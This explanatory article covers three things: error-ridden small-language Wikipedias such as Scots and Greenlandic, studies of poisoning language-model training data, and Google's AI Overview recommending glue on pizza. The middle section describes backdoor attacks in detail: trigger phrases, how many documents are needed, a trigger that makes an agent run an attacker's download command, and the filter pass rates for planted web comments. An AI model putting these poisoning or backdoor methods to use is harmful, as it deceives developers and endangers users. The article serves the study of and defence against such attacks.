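Scots is a language of Scotland closely related to English. Its Wikipedia has thousands of articles and is one of the largest free collections of the language online, according to ArtsJournal's *US Teen Wrote 20,000 Wikipedia Entries In a Language They Don’t Speak*. In 2013, a 12-year-old American who was enthusiastic about Scots but didn't speak it began contributing. Gizmodo reports that the child kept editing for seven years with little oversight. Verdict reports over 100,000 edits, apparently all in good faith. The child replaced individual English words with Scots ones, sometimes the wrong ones, so the articles kept English grammar and sentence structure.

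Reports agree that the teenager created more than 20,000 articles but differ on what share of the edition that was. Gizmodo gives roughly a third of about 60,000 articles, while ArtsJournal repeats a figure of 49% from the technology site Engadget. By the earlier formula for unequal participation, the edition had the equivalent of at most nine equally active authors if the share was a third, and at most about four if it was 49%.

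The problem came to light in August 2020, when a Reddit user called Ultach, who thought the edition's Scots was poor, looked through its public edit history and found the same name on page after page. People had complained about the language for years, but nobody had noticed how much of it came from one person. A Scottish newspaper's literary editor mocked it in 2008, five years before the teenager arrived, and in 2014 the magazine Slate wrote that the site read like someone speaking English in a Scottish accent.

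Scots speakers and editors from other Wikipedias then reviewed the articles and deleted most of the teenager's work. The edition shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021 and now has about 34,000. Developers who downloaded the text before the clean-up kept the bad articles unless they replaced their copy. No one appears to have measured whether any model wrote worse Scots as a result.

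### Greenlandic Wikipedia

Greenlandic, the official language of Greenland, has roughly 60,000 speakers. In *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), a member of Wikimedia's Language Committee, which decides when language editions open and close, counts only one or two Greenlandic contributors to the language's Wikipedia in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Some of the text came from experimental Greenlandic translation programs and, later, from AI tools such as Google Translate. The output was often nonsense, and the only active administrator, who has academic expertise in the language, had to find and delete it.

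Eurac Research's *Greenland*, which summarises a 2025 MIT Technology Review report, lists bad grammar, meaningless words and absurd factual claims among the errors. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the edition, found many pages that looked like Greenlandic to outsiders but were often wrong or unreadable. Neither account gives a count of the bad pages. The committee's "most articles" includes both short articles and unintelligible ones, and a short article may be correct.

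On 12 September 2025, the committee accepted a proposal to close the edition. Its reasons were the lack of a community, the risk of harm to the language and an apparently negative attitude in Greenland towards the project. Any remaining content was to move to the Incubator, a site where volunteers develop new language editions until the committee approves them.

### The translation loop

Eurac Research describes a "doom loop" in which poor translations become training data for the next translation system, which then produces more poor translations. For a language with few books or newspapers online, Wikipedia can be one of the largest sources of text, so its mistakes could make up a large share of a model's training data in that language. The evidence is much stronger for some steps of this loop than for others.

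The loop begins when someone posts a machine translation they can't check. This happened in the Greenlandic case, where people also moved from older translation programs to AI tools.

There is good evidence that these mistakes survive. A Malayalam article about cricket gave the surname of the player Everton Weekes as the Malayalam word for "weeks", and a physics article treated the surname of a textbook author, Lawn, as the word for grass. *An AI bot for polishing Malayalam Wikipedia articles* (2026), a post on the Wikimedia movement's blog, Diff, says that errors like these stayed up for years. They were hard to spot because the sentences around them read like normal Malayalam.

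Next, a developer trains a model on the text. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) names two influential multilingual models, mBERT and XLM, that were pretrained on Wikipedia. Wikipedia also supplied the training data for a widely used program that sorts Common Crawl pages by language. If the Wikipedia text in a language is bad, that program may misidentify the language and pick the wrong pages from the rest of the web too. Developers of the newest commercial models mostly don't disclose their training data, so it is only an inference that those models were trained on this text.

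The next step, in which the model picks up particular mistakes and repeats them, is also mostly inferred. One hint comes from a workshop in Taiwan with speakers of Seediq, an Indigenous language with four dialect communities. The organisers asked the chatbot Grok to consult Seediq Wikipedia and translate a paragraph from Chinese. The speakers found the translation understandable, with some odd grammar, but it mixed features of different dialects. Diff's *The First Step Toward Ethical AI Edit* (2026) gives a vague prompt and the retrieval system as possible causes. All four dialects share one language label, so the mixture could arise even if every article were written in good Seediq.

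Finally, someone posts the new translation on Wikipedia. People certainly post AI translations there, but no one seems to have traced a mistake from an old article through an AI translator into a new one. The Greenlandic case could also have a simpler explanation, since a translator with very little Greenlandic to learn from would write it badly even if every sentence it had seen were correct. Software also tends to split text in less common scripts into more tokens, which Diff's *Small wikis in the age of AI* (2026) links to lower accuracy. So bad output alone doesn't show that bad Wikipedia articles caused it.

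If the loop does operate, its strength depends heavily on how much of a language's text is machine translation. Suppose that people write some of the text without mistakes and a translator writes the rest, a share s. Each new version of the translator repeats mistakes at the rate at which they occur in its training text, and makes fresh ones in a further 5% of sentences. Its output replaces the older machine translations. An overall error rate of x then becomes s(x + 0.05) in the next round, and over many rounds it settles at

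x = 0.05s / (1 − s)

When a tenth of the text is machine translation, about 0.6% of sentences end up wrong. That share rises to 5% when half the text is machine translation, and to 45% when nine tenths is. These numbers show why the same careless translations would barely affect English but could ruin the written record of a language that few people write online. They aren't forecasts, because real developers filter their data and machine translators learn partly from related languages.

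### Audits of multilingual datasets

In an early systematic check of this kind of data, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers with a good command of about 70 languages (*Quality at a Glance*, 2021). They examined 205 single-language portions of five public datasets, concentrating on the smallest portions. For each portion, one person labelled a random sample of up to 100 lines, marking each line as correct, in the wrong language or not language at all. In datasets of paired translations, a line could also be marked as a wrong translation. For languages that nobody on the team spoke, volunteers made educated guesses using dictionaries and web searches.

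| Dataset | Languages audited | Correct, counting languages equally | Correct, weighted by size | Languages less than half correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 |

Every dataset looks better when larger languages are given more weight. In OSCAR, the samples for 7 of the 51 audited languages contained no correct lines, but a developer who checked random lines from the whole dataset would see almost nothing wrong. Across all five datasets, 15 of the 205 samples contained no correct lines.

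WikiMatrix is the only one of the five datasets made entirely from Wikipedia, and it has the lowest score. It consists of sentence pairs that software took from different language editions and judged to be translations of each other. With each language weighted equally, 68% of the pairs were in the right two languages but didn't match in meaning, and only about 8% had text in the wrong language or text that wasn't language. Most of the errors therefore came from the matching software, and the low score is weak evidence of how good the articles are.

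Kreutzer and colleagues call their error rates rough estimates. They didn't choose the languages at random, and they read at most 0.002% of the sentences in any dataset. They also asked the volunteers to be lenient, so the true quality may be lower.

Tatariya and colleagues ran every Wikipedia edition except the English one through filters that developers normally use on messy web pages, assuming that good text would lose little. The first filter removed characters from scripts that the language doesn't officially use. For example, it caught an Assamese article on Alexander Fleming that was mostly a copy of the English one. The second removed articles with exactly the same text. The third removed near-duplicates, defined as articles with an estimated Jaccard similarity above 0.85. Jaccard similarity is the number of different text fragments that two articles share, divided by the total number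 of different fragments in the two articles.

The filters removed 29% of all articles but only 12% of the characters, because most of the rejected articles were short. Almost all of the lost articles were near-duplicates. In Dagbani, a language of Ghana, 48 municipalities had the same template as their page. The Yorùbá edition lost almost 60% of its 33,819 articles to the exact-match filter alone, and many of those contained only the word for "reference". The Cebuano edition, from the Philippines, lost 80% of its 6.1 million articles, nearly all of which had been created by a program called Lsjbot.

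Small editions aren't always worse than large ones. Tatariya and colleagues sorted the editions into four tiers by how much of their text survived filtering, and 113 of the languages with the least data available were in the top tier. Swedish and Vietnamese, which have far more data, fell into the third tier because of their bot-written articles. But a high tier shows only that the text is varied and in the right script. An English article with Scots words dropped into it passes both checks, as does fluent-looking machine-translated Greenlandic.

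The study also comes closest to measuring how poor Wikipedia text affects a model. Tatariya and colleagues trained models on raw and on filtered Wikipedia in three settings. The models trained on filtered text mostly matched or beat the others despite having less training text, and the largest gains were in the lower-quality editions. However, most of the removed articles were repetitive, so the experiment mainly tests the effect of templates and duplicates. Testing the translation loop would require training the same model with and without known mistranslations and asking speakers to judge the output, which no published study appears to have done.

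### How much difference more editors make

Large editions have many more people who can catch mistakes, and the limited evidence on their accuracy is fairly favourable. In the best-known test, from 2005, the journal Nature asked experts to compare science articles from English Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica without telling them which was which. In 42 pairs, they found about four errors per Wikipedia article and three per Britannica article, and a total of four serious errors in each encyclopedia's articles. Britannica disputed the method. The test is also more than twenty years old and covered only science articles in English, so it can't support a claim about Wikipedia in general.

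A Wikipedia edition that is good on average can also contain bad pages. In May 2005 an anonymous user added false and damaging allegations about the American journalist John Seigenthaler to an English article, and they stayed up for months. High edit counts don't prove that people are checking a page, either. Wikimedia publishes a "depth" score for each edition as a rough measure of collaboration, but the score can be raised by bots and by edit wars, in which users repeatedly undo each other's changes.

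A recent dispute shows what a large community can do about poor translations. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of language models. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors noticed errors the translations had introduced. Editors also learned that OKA had hired translators without checking their native language or English, according to Mynavi News' *WikipediaでAI翻訳のミス続出、5回でブロックされる新ルールとは* (2026). Since 22 February 2026, an OKA translator who receives four warnings within six months for content that fails checking can be blocked without further warning if another problem occurs. Editors may delete a blocked translator's work unless a trusted editor vouches for it.

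Even so, the response was slow. Mynavi News traces complaints about the translations to OKA's early days, and OKA dates from 2022. In *Ten thousand translated articles* (Diff, 2026), OKA's founder describes an evaluation of 119 articles in ten language pairs. Translators changed 27% of the AI-generated text before publication, and 5% to 6% of the errors altered the meaning. These figures cover only the mistakes that translators caught, and the dispute was about mistakes they had missed.

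English Wikipedia has also introduced fast deletion of AI-generated text and organised a clean-up project, which a small edition could hardly staff. According to a post on Diff, the Gujarati edition had about 30,800 articles, three administrators and 84 people who had edited in the past month in May 2026, so each active editor would have to watch about 370 articles. The same post cites evidence in favour of translation tools. Across the Wikipedias in Indian languages, the number of articles made with Wikimedia's translation tool, which drafts text for a person to accept or change, grew from under 11,000 to 59,641 in three years, and editors delete these articles less often than those written from scratch. That is encouraging, but a low deletion rate is weaker evidence of quality where few people check articles.

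A few committed people can still build a Wikipedia edition. Wikimedia Norge's *From the incubator to the world congratulations Inari Sámi Wikipedia* (2020) credits only seven or eight contributors with creating the Wikipedia in Inari Sámi, a language of northern Finland. The edition opened after the Language Committee, whose members include linguists, approved it.

AI may also help with repairs. In August 2026 a Malayalam Wikipedian proposed AksharaBot, which uses the language model Claude to correct grammar and wording. One AI agent suggests a correction, and a conventional program rejects it if any link, reference or digit has changed. A second agent then judges whether the meaning is still the same. These checks have stopped 380 corrections. One of them rightly changed "white" to "red" blood cells in an article about a urine test, but it was rejected because the bot may not alter facts.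 The bot has made 888 edits, and according to Diff nobody has reverted any of them, but the edition has too few editors for that to be strong evidence. The bot has also listed about 7,660 factual problems that someone who reads Malayalam still needs to fix.

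## How many poisoned documents it takes to change a trained model

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to give a language model a hidden fault, and that it took no more documents to do this to a large model than to a small one. Someone who wants to influence a model may therefore need to write far less than the teenager who wrote much of Scots Wikipedia.

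The fault was a backdoor, a behaviour that a model learns from poisoned training data and shows only when its input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so they usually miss the backdoor. The experiment didn't test whether 250 forum posts could also make a model repeat a false claim, and other studies suggest that the number of documents needed depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do.

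### The 250-document experiment

Earlier experiments on poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. That assumption makes large models look safer, because developers train them on more text. Under a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 20 training tokens per weight, which is 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million weights and 260 billion for one with 13 billion. The attacker would therefore have to write more than 20 times as much to poison the same share of the larger model's data.

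Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough instead. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained each size on the amount of text that the rule recommends, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and trained every version three times with different random seeds.

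Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger (the word "sudo" in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model had learned to follow instructions.

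To measure whether the attack worked, the researchers gave each model 300 openings from ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. If a model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20, while random tokens have a much higher perplexity. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, which meant that the text was noticeably damaged.

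By the end of training, 250 or 500 poisoned documents had raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The threshold for this backdoor therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents, and the team did not test any number in between.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. The table shows this percentage for the other model sizes, along with how many poisoned documents would make up 0.1% of each model's training data.

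| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

These documents were much longer than most forum posts. At the usual rate of about three English words to four tokens, 1,680 tokens is about 1,260 words. The experiment only used poisoned documents from the same range of lengths, so it doesn't show whether 250 short comments would have worked.

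### Why the share hardly mattered

The most likely reason is that no clean document in the training data showed the trigger followed by normal text. Pretraining teaches a model to match the proportions in its data, and gibberish follows the trigger 100% of the time, however many documents about cooking or law the developer adds. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by the extra clean text.

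Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from the halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

But the number isn't the same for every backdoor. In a related test, the team trained Pythia on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. A batch is the group of texts a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. Four batches of 1,024 examples each, about 4,100 in total, were enough for a high success rate, whether the model was a quarter, half or almost fully trained. Concentrating the poisoned examples this way is inefficient, possibly because a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

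Clean text can still weaken an existing backdoor. When Souly and colleagues trained poisoned versions of Pythia on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the German backdoor gradually became less reliable. In three versions, the backdoor worked almost perfectly at first but declined at different speeds. The team drew no conclusion about why, because it had only three versions to compare.

They also tested fine-tuning, the further training that shapes how a pretrained model answers requests. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a three-word trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. An 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000, according to the curve they fitted to the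 results. They caution that slightly different data could have produced a different curve.

The team also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data, and lowering it from the highest setting tested to the lowest raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The public has less opportunity to tamper with fine-tuning data, since developers often get it from contractors.

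Fine-tuning can remove backdoors too. Souly and colleagues trained the German-switching models on German questions with English answers, imitating how developers train out bad behaviour. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and a similar procedure cut it almost to zero in Pythia. They acknowledge that they didn't show a backdoor from pretraining surviving the full process that turns a model into a chatbot.

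### False claims that need no trigger

A false claim about a familiar subject differs from a rare trigger because the training data already contain other text about the subject. If k planted documents contradict c accurate ones on the same point, a model that answers in proportion to its data will give the planted answer with probability k/(k + c). With 250 planted and 10,000 accurate documents, this is about 2.4%. If the developer collects ten times as much text and the accurate documents rise to 100,000, it falls to about 0.25%. By this reasoning, the effect depends on the planted documents' share of the text on that subject, rather than their share of the whole collection. A false claim in a data void, where there is little other text on the subject, would behave more like a trigger.

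In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of false medical claims in training data. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 50,000 false articles, 5,000 for each medical term, for under $100. They then trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 31.4 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of 22 datasets, with 0.5% or 1% of the text replaced by the false articles. The attack used no trigger. To assess the harm, they reviewed hundreds of passages the models wrote from openings such as the name of a condition followed by "treatment".

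These shares represent far more text than Souly and colleagues used in their backdoor experiment. The false articles averaged 600 tokens, so 0.5% of the training data equals about 260,000 articles, roughly a thousand times the number of documents in that experiment.

But the team also tried much smaller amounts. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, according to a summary by NYU Langone, a New York medical centre. That would be about 520 articles for the 1.3-billion-weight models, and about 1,750 for a larger model in the same study, which had 4 billion weights and 104.7 billion training tokens.

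Both numbers are close enough to 250 to show that a modest amount of false text can have some effect without a trigger. But Souly and colleagues' models reliably broke down after the trigger, whereas these models wrote harmful passages more often than before. The latter were also plain text-completion models, without the later training a chatbot gets. The amount of competing text also varies a great deal between medical subjects. Among the terms that Alber and colleagues counted in the Pile, depression, strokes and blood pressure are some of the most frequent, and the names of specific drugs are some of the rarest.

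Common medical benchmarks didn't reveal the damage, because the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones. Alber and colleagues therefore built a tool to check what a model writes. GPT-4 extracts the medical statements from a passage, and a program compares them with a database of 416,302 known relationships between medical concepts. The tool caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested several shares of poisoned data at several model sizes in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, which makes their study more useful for separating the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They tried to make models prefer Citroen to Renault, Boeing to Airbus, and Pfizer to Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first company, planted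 40 in the training data and kept 20 for testing. The test compared how probable the model found a favourable answer with how probable it found the same answer with the names swapped. A score of 50% means no preference, and clean models scored between 51% and 57%.

The models had from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights and about 40 training tokens per weight, which makes it possible to calculate how many planted tokens each model was trained on. The shifts in the table are increases, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size. For instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on example conversations, Graf and colleagues used clean conversations.

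| Weights | Planted share | Planted tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 | +2.6 |

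The shift in preferences after pretraining follows the number of planted tokens much more closely than their share of the training data. The first two models were trained on about the same amount of planted text, and their preferences shifted by similar amounts, although the second was trained on about 11 times as much clean text. The fourth and fifth models show the same pattern. This doesn't fit well with the simple account that accurate text dilutes a false claim.

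There are at least two possible explanations. The web contains a lot about Citroen and Renault, but probably few direct answers to whether Citroen is the better brand for rough roads, so the models may have seen little text that contradicted the planted answers. Or larger models may learn more from each planted example, which would compensate for the extra clean text. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the larger models were also trained on more data.

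After instruction tuning, most of the preference disappeared in the larger models. With only 20 test questions for each pair, a remaining shift of two or three points may be due to chance. The test also measured which of two prepared answers was more probable under the model, and a small change in that probability might not change a chatbot's answer. Neither this study nor Alber and colleagues' shows that 250 posts can make a finished chatbot get a well-documented fact wrong.

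### When 50,000 documents did very little

Even with a trigger, 250 documents may not be enough. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor in models that issue commands on a user's computer. When the trigger appeared, the model was meant to issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website.

The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then used clean data to turn each model into a command-line assistant in three stages. They trained it first on good examples to imitate, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks that a program could check.

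Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. One was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, placed in a message attached to an unrelated task. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally in a request from someone who works at Anthropic. The most effective poison was ordinary prose that presented the link between trigger and command as a fact, for example in a note about a software change. Made-up conversations that demonstrated the behaviour worked much less well.

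Poison made up 0.1% of the training data in the main experiment, or about 500,000 documents, judging by the counts given for smaller shares. Each model attempted every request 32 times, and the team counted a success if the harmful command appeared at least once. For the largest model, the file-path trigger worked on 92.7% of requests by this generous measure, and the punctuation trigger worked on 10.5%. On a single attempt, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%.

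They then reduced the amount of poison. The table shows the results for the punctuation trigger after all three stages, again with 32 attempts. Each row is a single training run.

| Weights | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Requests on which the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% |
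| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.6% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that the backdoor survived in the largest model with only 2,500 documents. The 4-billion-parameter models in these low-dose runs never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger. Still, 1.4% is a weak effect, and the rate on a single attempt was 0.07%. With 250 documents, the backdoor failed in all five runs, three of which used the file-path trigger.

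The amount of text doesn't explain the difference from the 2025 result. These documents were about 200 tokens long, so 2,500 of them contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues didn't test why the low doses were weak, but differences between the two experiments suggest some possible reasons. Hu and colleagues' models had to produce one exact command, whereas any gibberish would have passed the earlier test. They also had to apply a rule from prose documents in conversations with a user, and retain it through three further stages of training. Souly and colleagues tested their main backdoor immediately after pretraining, on text in the same form as the poison.

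Some requests may also have made the model less likely to respond to the trigger. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is a more natural response. The punctuation marks accompanied tasks such as checking when someone last changed a file, which call for a quite different command. This could partly explain why the file-path trigger worked so much better, although the two triggers also differ in other ways.

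The low-dose figures are hard to interpret because each comes from a single run. Even at the full 0.1% dose, three runs of the largest model with the punctuation trigger produced success rates from 3.8% to 20.0%. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% with 50,000 documents, but three runs with about ten times as many averaged 4.0%, and none exceeded 9.4%. The runs with more poison also used more clean text, so either chance or dilution could explain the lower rates. The difference between 0.8% and 1.4% in the largest model means very little, and another run with 50,000 documents might have given a much higher figure.

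None of this contradicts the finding that 250 documents can make a model write gibberish. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poison, and in this case they apparently do. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable when the poisoned share stayed at 0.1%, but they couldn't test models close to the size of commercial ones.

### Getting text into a training set

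In all of these training experiments, the researchers put the poison into the data themselves. An outsider would first have to get it through a developer's crawler and filters.

In 2023, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues argued in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* that outsiders could poison training data in two ways. First, some public datasets were lists of web addresses without the pages, so a person who bought an expired address could control what later users of the dataset downloaded from it. Second, developers usually train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, so a false edit made shortly before a snapshot could stay in the training data even if editors soon removed it from the live page.

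Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini's team that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text in this way. They convert this to about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset, which implies that Wikipedia makes up about 4% of Dolma. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia's share of the newer Dolma 3 much lower, at 0.067% of documents. The two shares come from different versions of the dataset, and the first is measured in tokens rather than documents, but the importance of this route clearly depends on how heavily a developer uses Wikipedia.

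Alber and colleagues sorted the 22 parts of the Pile by how easily outsiders could add false text if someone rebuilt the collection today. They classed seven as vulnerable, including Common Crawl, Stack Exchange and the Reddit-filtered OpenWebText. They classed Wikipedia as stable because it has active editors, but noted that vandalism of less popular articles may go unnoticed. By that reasoning, Wikipedia's small-language editions would be hard to call stable.

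Most training text comes from the wider web, where many pages let visitors leave comments. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would reach the finished training data. They used saved pages from Common Crawl, so they didn't post anything on real websites. They replaced the existing comments with short planted questions and answers, then ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3.

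Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. When software extracted the plain text, 71.9% of the planted comments were still there. Rules on things such as length and repetition then kept 28.8% of the pages, a check for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest. Together, these three filters kept 5.5% of pages. Multiplying that by the first two figures gives about 0.13% of all pages where a planted comment would remain.

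From this, Graf and colleagues concluded that an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training data would have to try between 100,000 and a million webpages. That range includes pages with no comments. Among pages with comments, about 4% would make it into the training data, so 250 successes would take about 6,300 attempts if every site accepted the comment, which many wouldn't. They acknowledge that sites may have protections against automated posting that aren't visible in a saved page. Replacing existing comments also assumes that no moderator deletes the new one before a crawler arrives.

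The paper also points out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. This comparison makes the threat look larger than it is. Reaching 0.13% would require planting a comment on every page in the crawl that has a comment section, and the planted comments, which averaged under 40 words, were far shorter than a typical encyclopedia article.

The filters did little to single out planted text. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. The filters score each page as a whole, so a short false comment can pass if the article above it is good. Deduplication made no difference either, because it removed duplicate documents, and two pages that share a comment are still different documents. Developers could reduce the risk by leaving out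 comment sections, though this would also remove honest discussion, or by giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.

These estimates apply to one set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed the effect of gibberish attacks like the one in the 250-document experiment, but about two thirds of the planted false claims survived.

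## The Reddit joke that became Google's advice to put glue on pizza

In the training experiments, changing a model's output took at least a couple of hundred planted documents, and often many more. Retrieval can give a single post far more influence. In May 2024 Google told people to put glue on pizza, and the advice almost certainly came from one joke comment that a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier.

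### The comment behind the answer

Google had just introduced AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. An AI Overview is a summary that appears above the usual search results, with links to web pages. A version of Google's Gemini model writes it using pages the search engine has found. A screenshot of the overview for the search "cheese not sticking to pizza" spread on X. Landymore reports in *The Reason That Google’s AI Suggests Using Glue on Pizza* that the overview first suggested mixing cheese into the sauce, then recommended stirring in "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to make the sauce tackier.

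Readers traced this to a Reddit thread called "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily". The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* reports that a user named fucksmith had recommended glue there, adding that "any glue will work as long as it's non-toxic". The thread's top comment was a sensible one, "Too much sauce, bro", and the glue comment had only eight upvotes.

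Nobody outside Google has seen which pages the system fetched, but there is strong evidence that the Reddit comment was the source. Both the comment and Google's answer specify non-toxic glue. Another version of the answer, quoted in The Verge's *Google promised a better search experience*, also names Elmer's, the commenter's favourite brand. In *AI Overviews*, a post of 30 May 2024, Google's head of Search, Liz Reid, gave the glue advice as an example of forum content, although she didn't name Reddit.

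Before people found the thread, some suspected that the advice came from a food photography trick, according to Foodie's *PSA — Please Don't Use Glue To Make Cheese Stick To Pizza*. But photographers mix glue into the mozzarella to make it stretch, while the overview's advice was to add it to the sauce. They also have little reason to specify non-toxic glue, since nobody will eat the pizza.

Retrieval is a better explanation for the advice than training on huge amounts of web text, which Landymore and some Reddit users blamed. One comment among billions of pages has very little effect on a model's weights, and Reid wrote that AI Overviews are "not simply generating an output based on training data" but work with the search engine's ranking systems. Two weeks after her post, the same advice appeared again, with a link to a news article about the original mistake. That article was too recent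 to have reached the answer through pretraining. The model may also have seen the joke in training, but retrieval would explain the answer even if it hadn't.

### Steps at which Google could have caught the joke

Google hasn't published a record of this search, but a system of this kind has to choose pages, pick out passages, interpret them and write an answer. The thread was a reasonable choice, because its title is almost identical to the query and its top comment was correct.

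The trouble began with the choice of passage. The comment "Too much sauce, bro" contains none of the query's main words, which were "cheese", "sticking" and "pizza". It is a complete answer only when read with the thread's title, and software that splits a thread into separate comments can lose that connection. The glue comment makes sense on its own because it states the problem, gives a remedy with an exact quantity and explains why it should work. The joke depends on imitating a helpful reply, so it has the features that raise a relevance score.

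Giving more weight to votes would have favoured the comment about sauce, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Goyal and colleagues found that Reddit's own AI search favours both prominent comments and instructional language. Here, the first preference would have favoured the sauce comment and the second would have favoured the glue joke.

A model that recognised the joke could still have left it out of its answer, but models in 2024 were unreliable at recognising sarcasm. In *SarcasmBench* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the best models, correctly classified 73.3% of one collection of online debate posts as sarcastic or sincere. Four smaller models got fewer than half right. The tested models had an easier task than Google's, because they were asked whether the text was sarcastic.

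Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional RAG LLMs*, studied how models handle sarcastic text when answering questions about something else. They used language models to make Wikipedia passages sarcastic, keeping the facts in some and distorting them in others. They then tried telling the answering model to consider tone, labelling sarcastic passages with a separate detector, and rewriting the passages neutrally. In a follow-up, *Reading with Intent* (2025), neutral rewriting improved performance by 2.8% on average when the sarcastic passages were factually correct. This brought performance back to its level on the original passages, so the tone alone had caused some mistakes.

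Rewriting the Reddit comment in neutral language wouldn't have prevented the bad advice, because the neutral version would still recommend glue. The comment has few of the usual signs of sarcasm, and readers recognise the joke mainly because they know glue isn't food.

Checking other sources would have been a better safeguard, because good advice on this problem was easy to find. In *Slippery Cheese* (2005), a thread on the forum Ask MetaFilter, the user whose reply was marked as the best answer blamed too much sauce. PMQ, a trade magazine for pizzerias, compared shredded, diced and torn cheese and also concluded that the real problem is too much sauce. The top Reddit comment also supported using less sauce, so three sources gave that advice and one suggested adding glue.

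If Google had required every remedy to appear in two independent sources, the system would have rejected the glue. That rule would also exclude good tips that only one person has written down. Reid described AI Overviews as "built to only show information that is backed up by top web results", but a joke in one result can meet that standard if the system doesn't check whether other pages support it.

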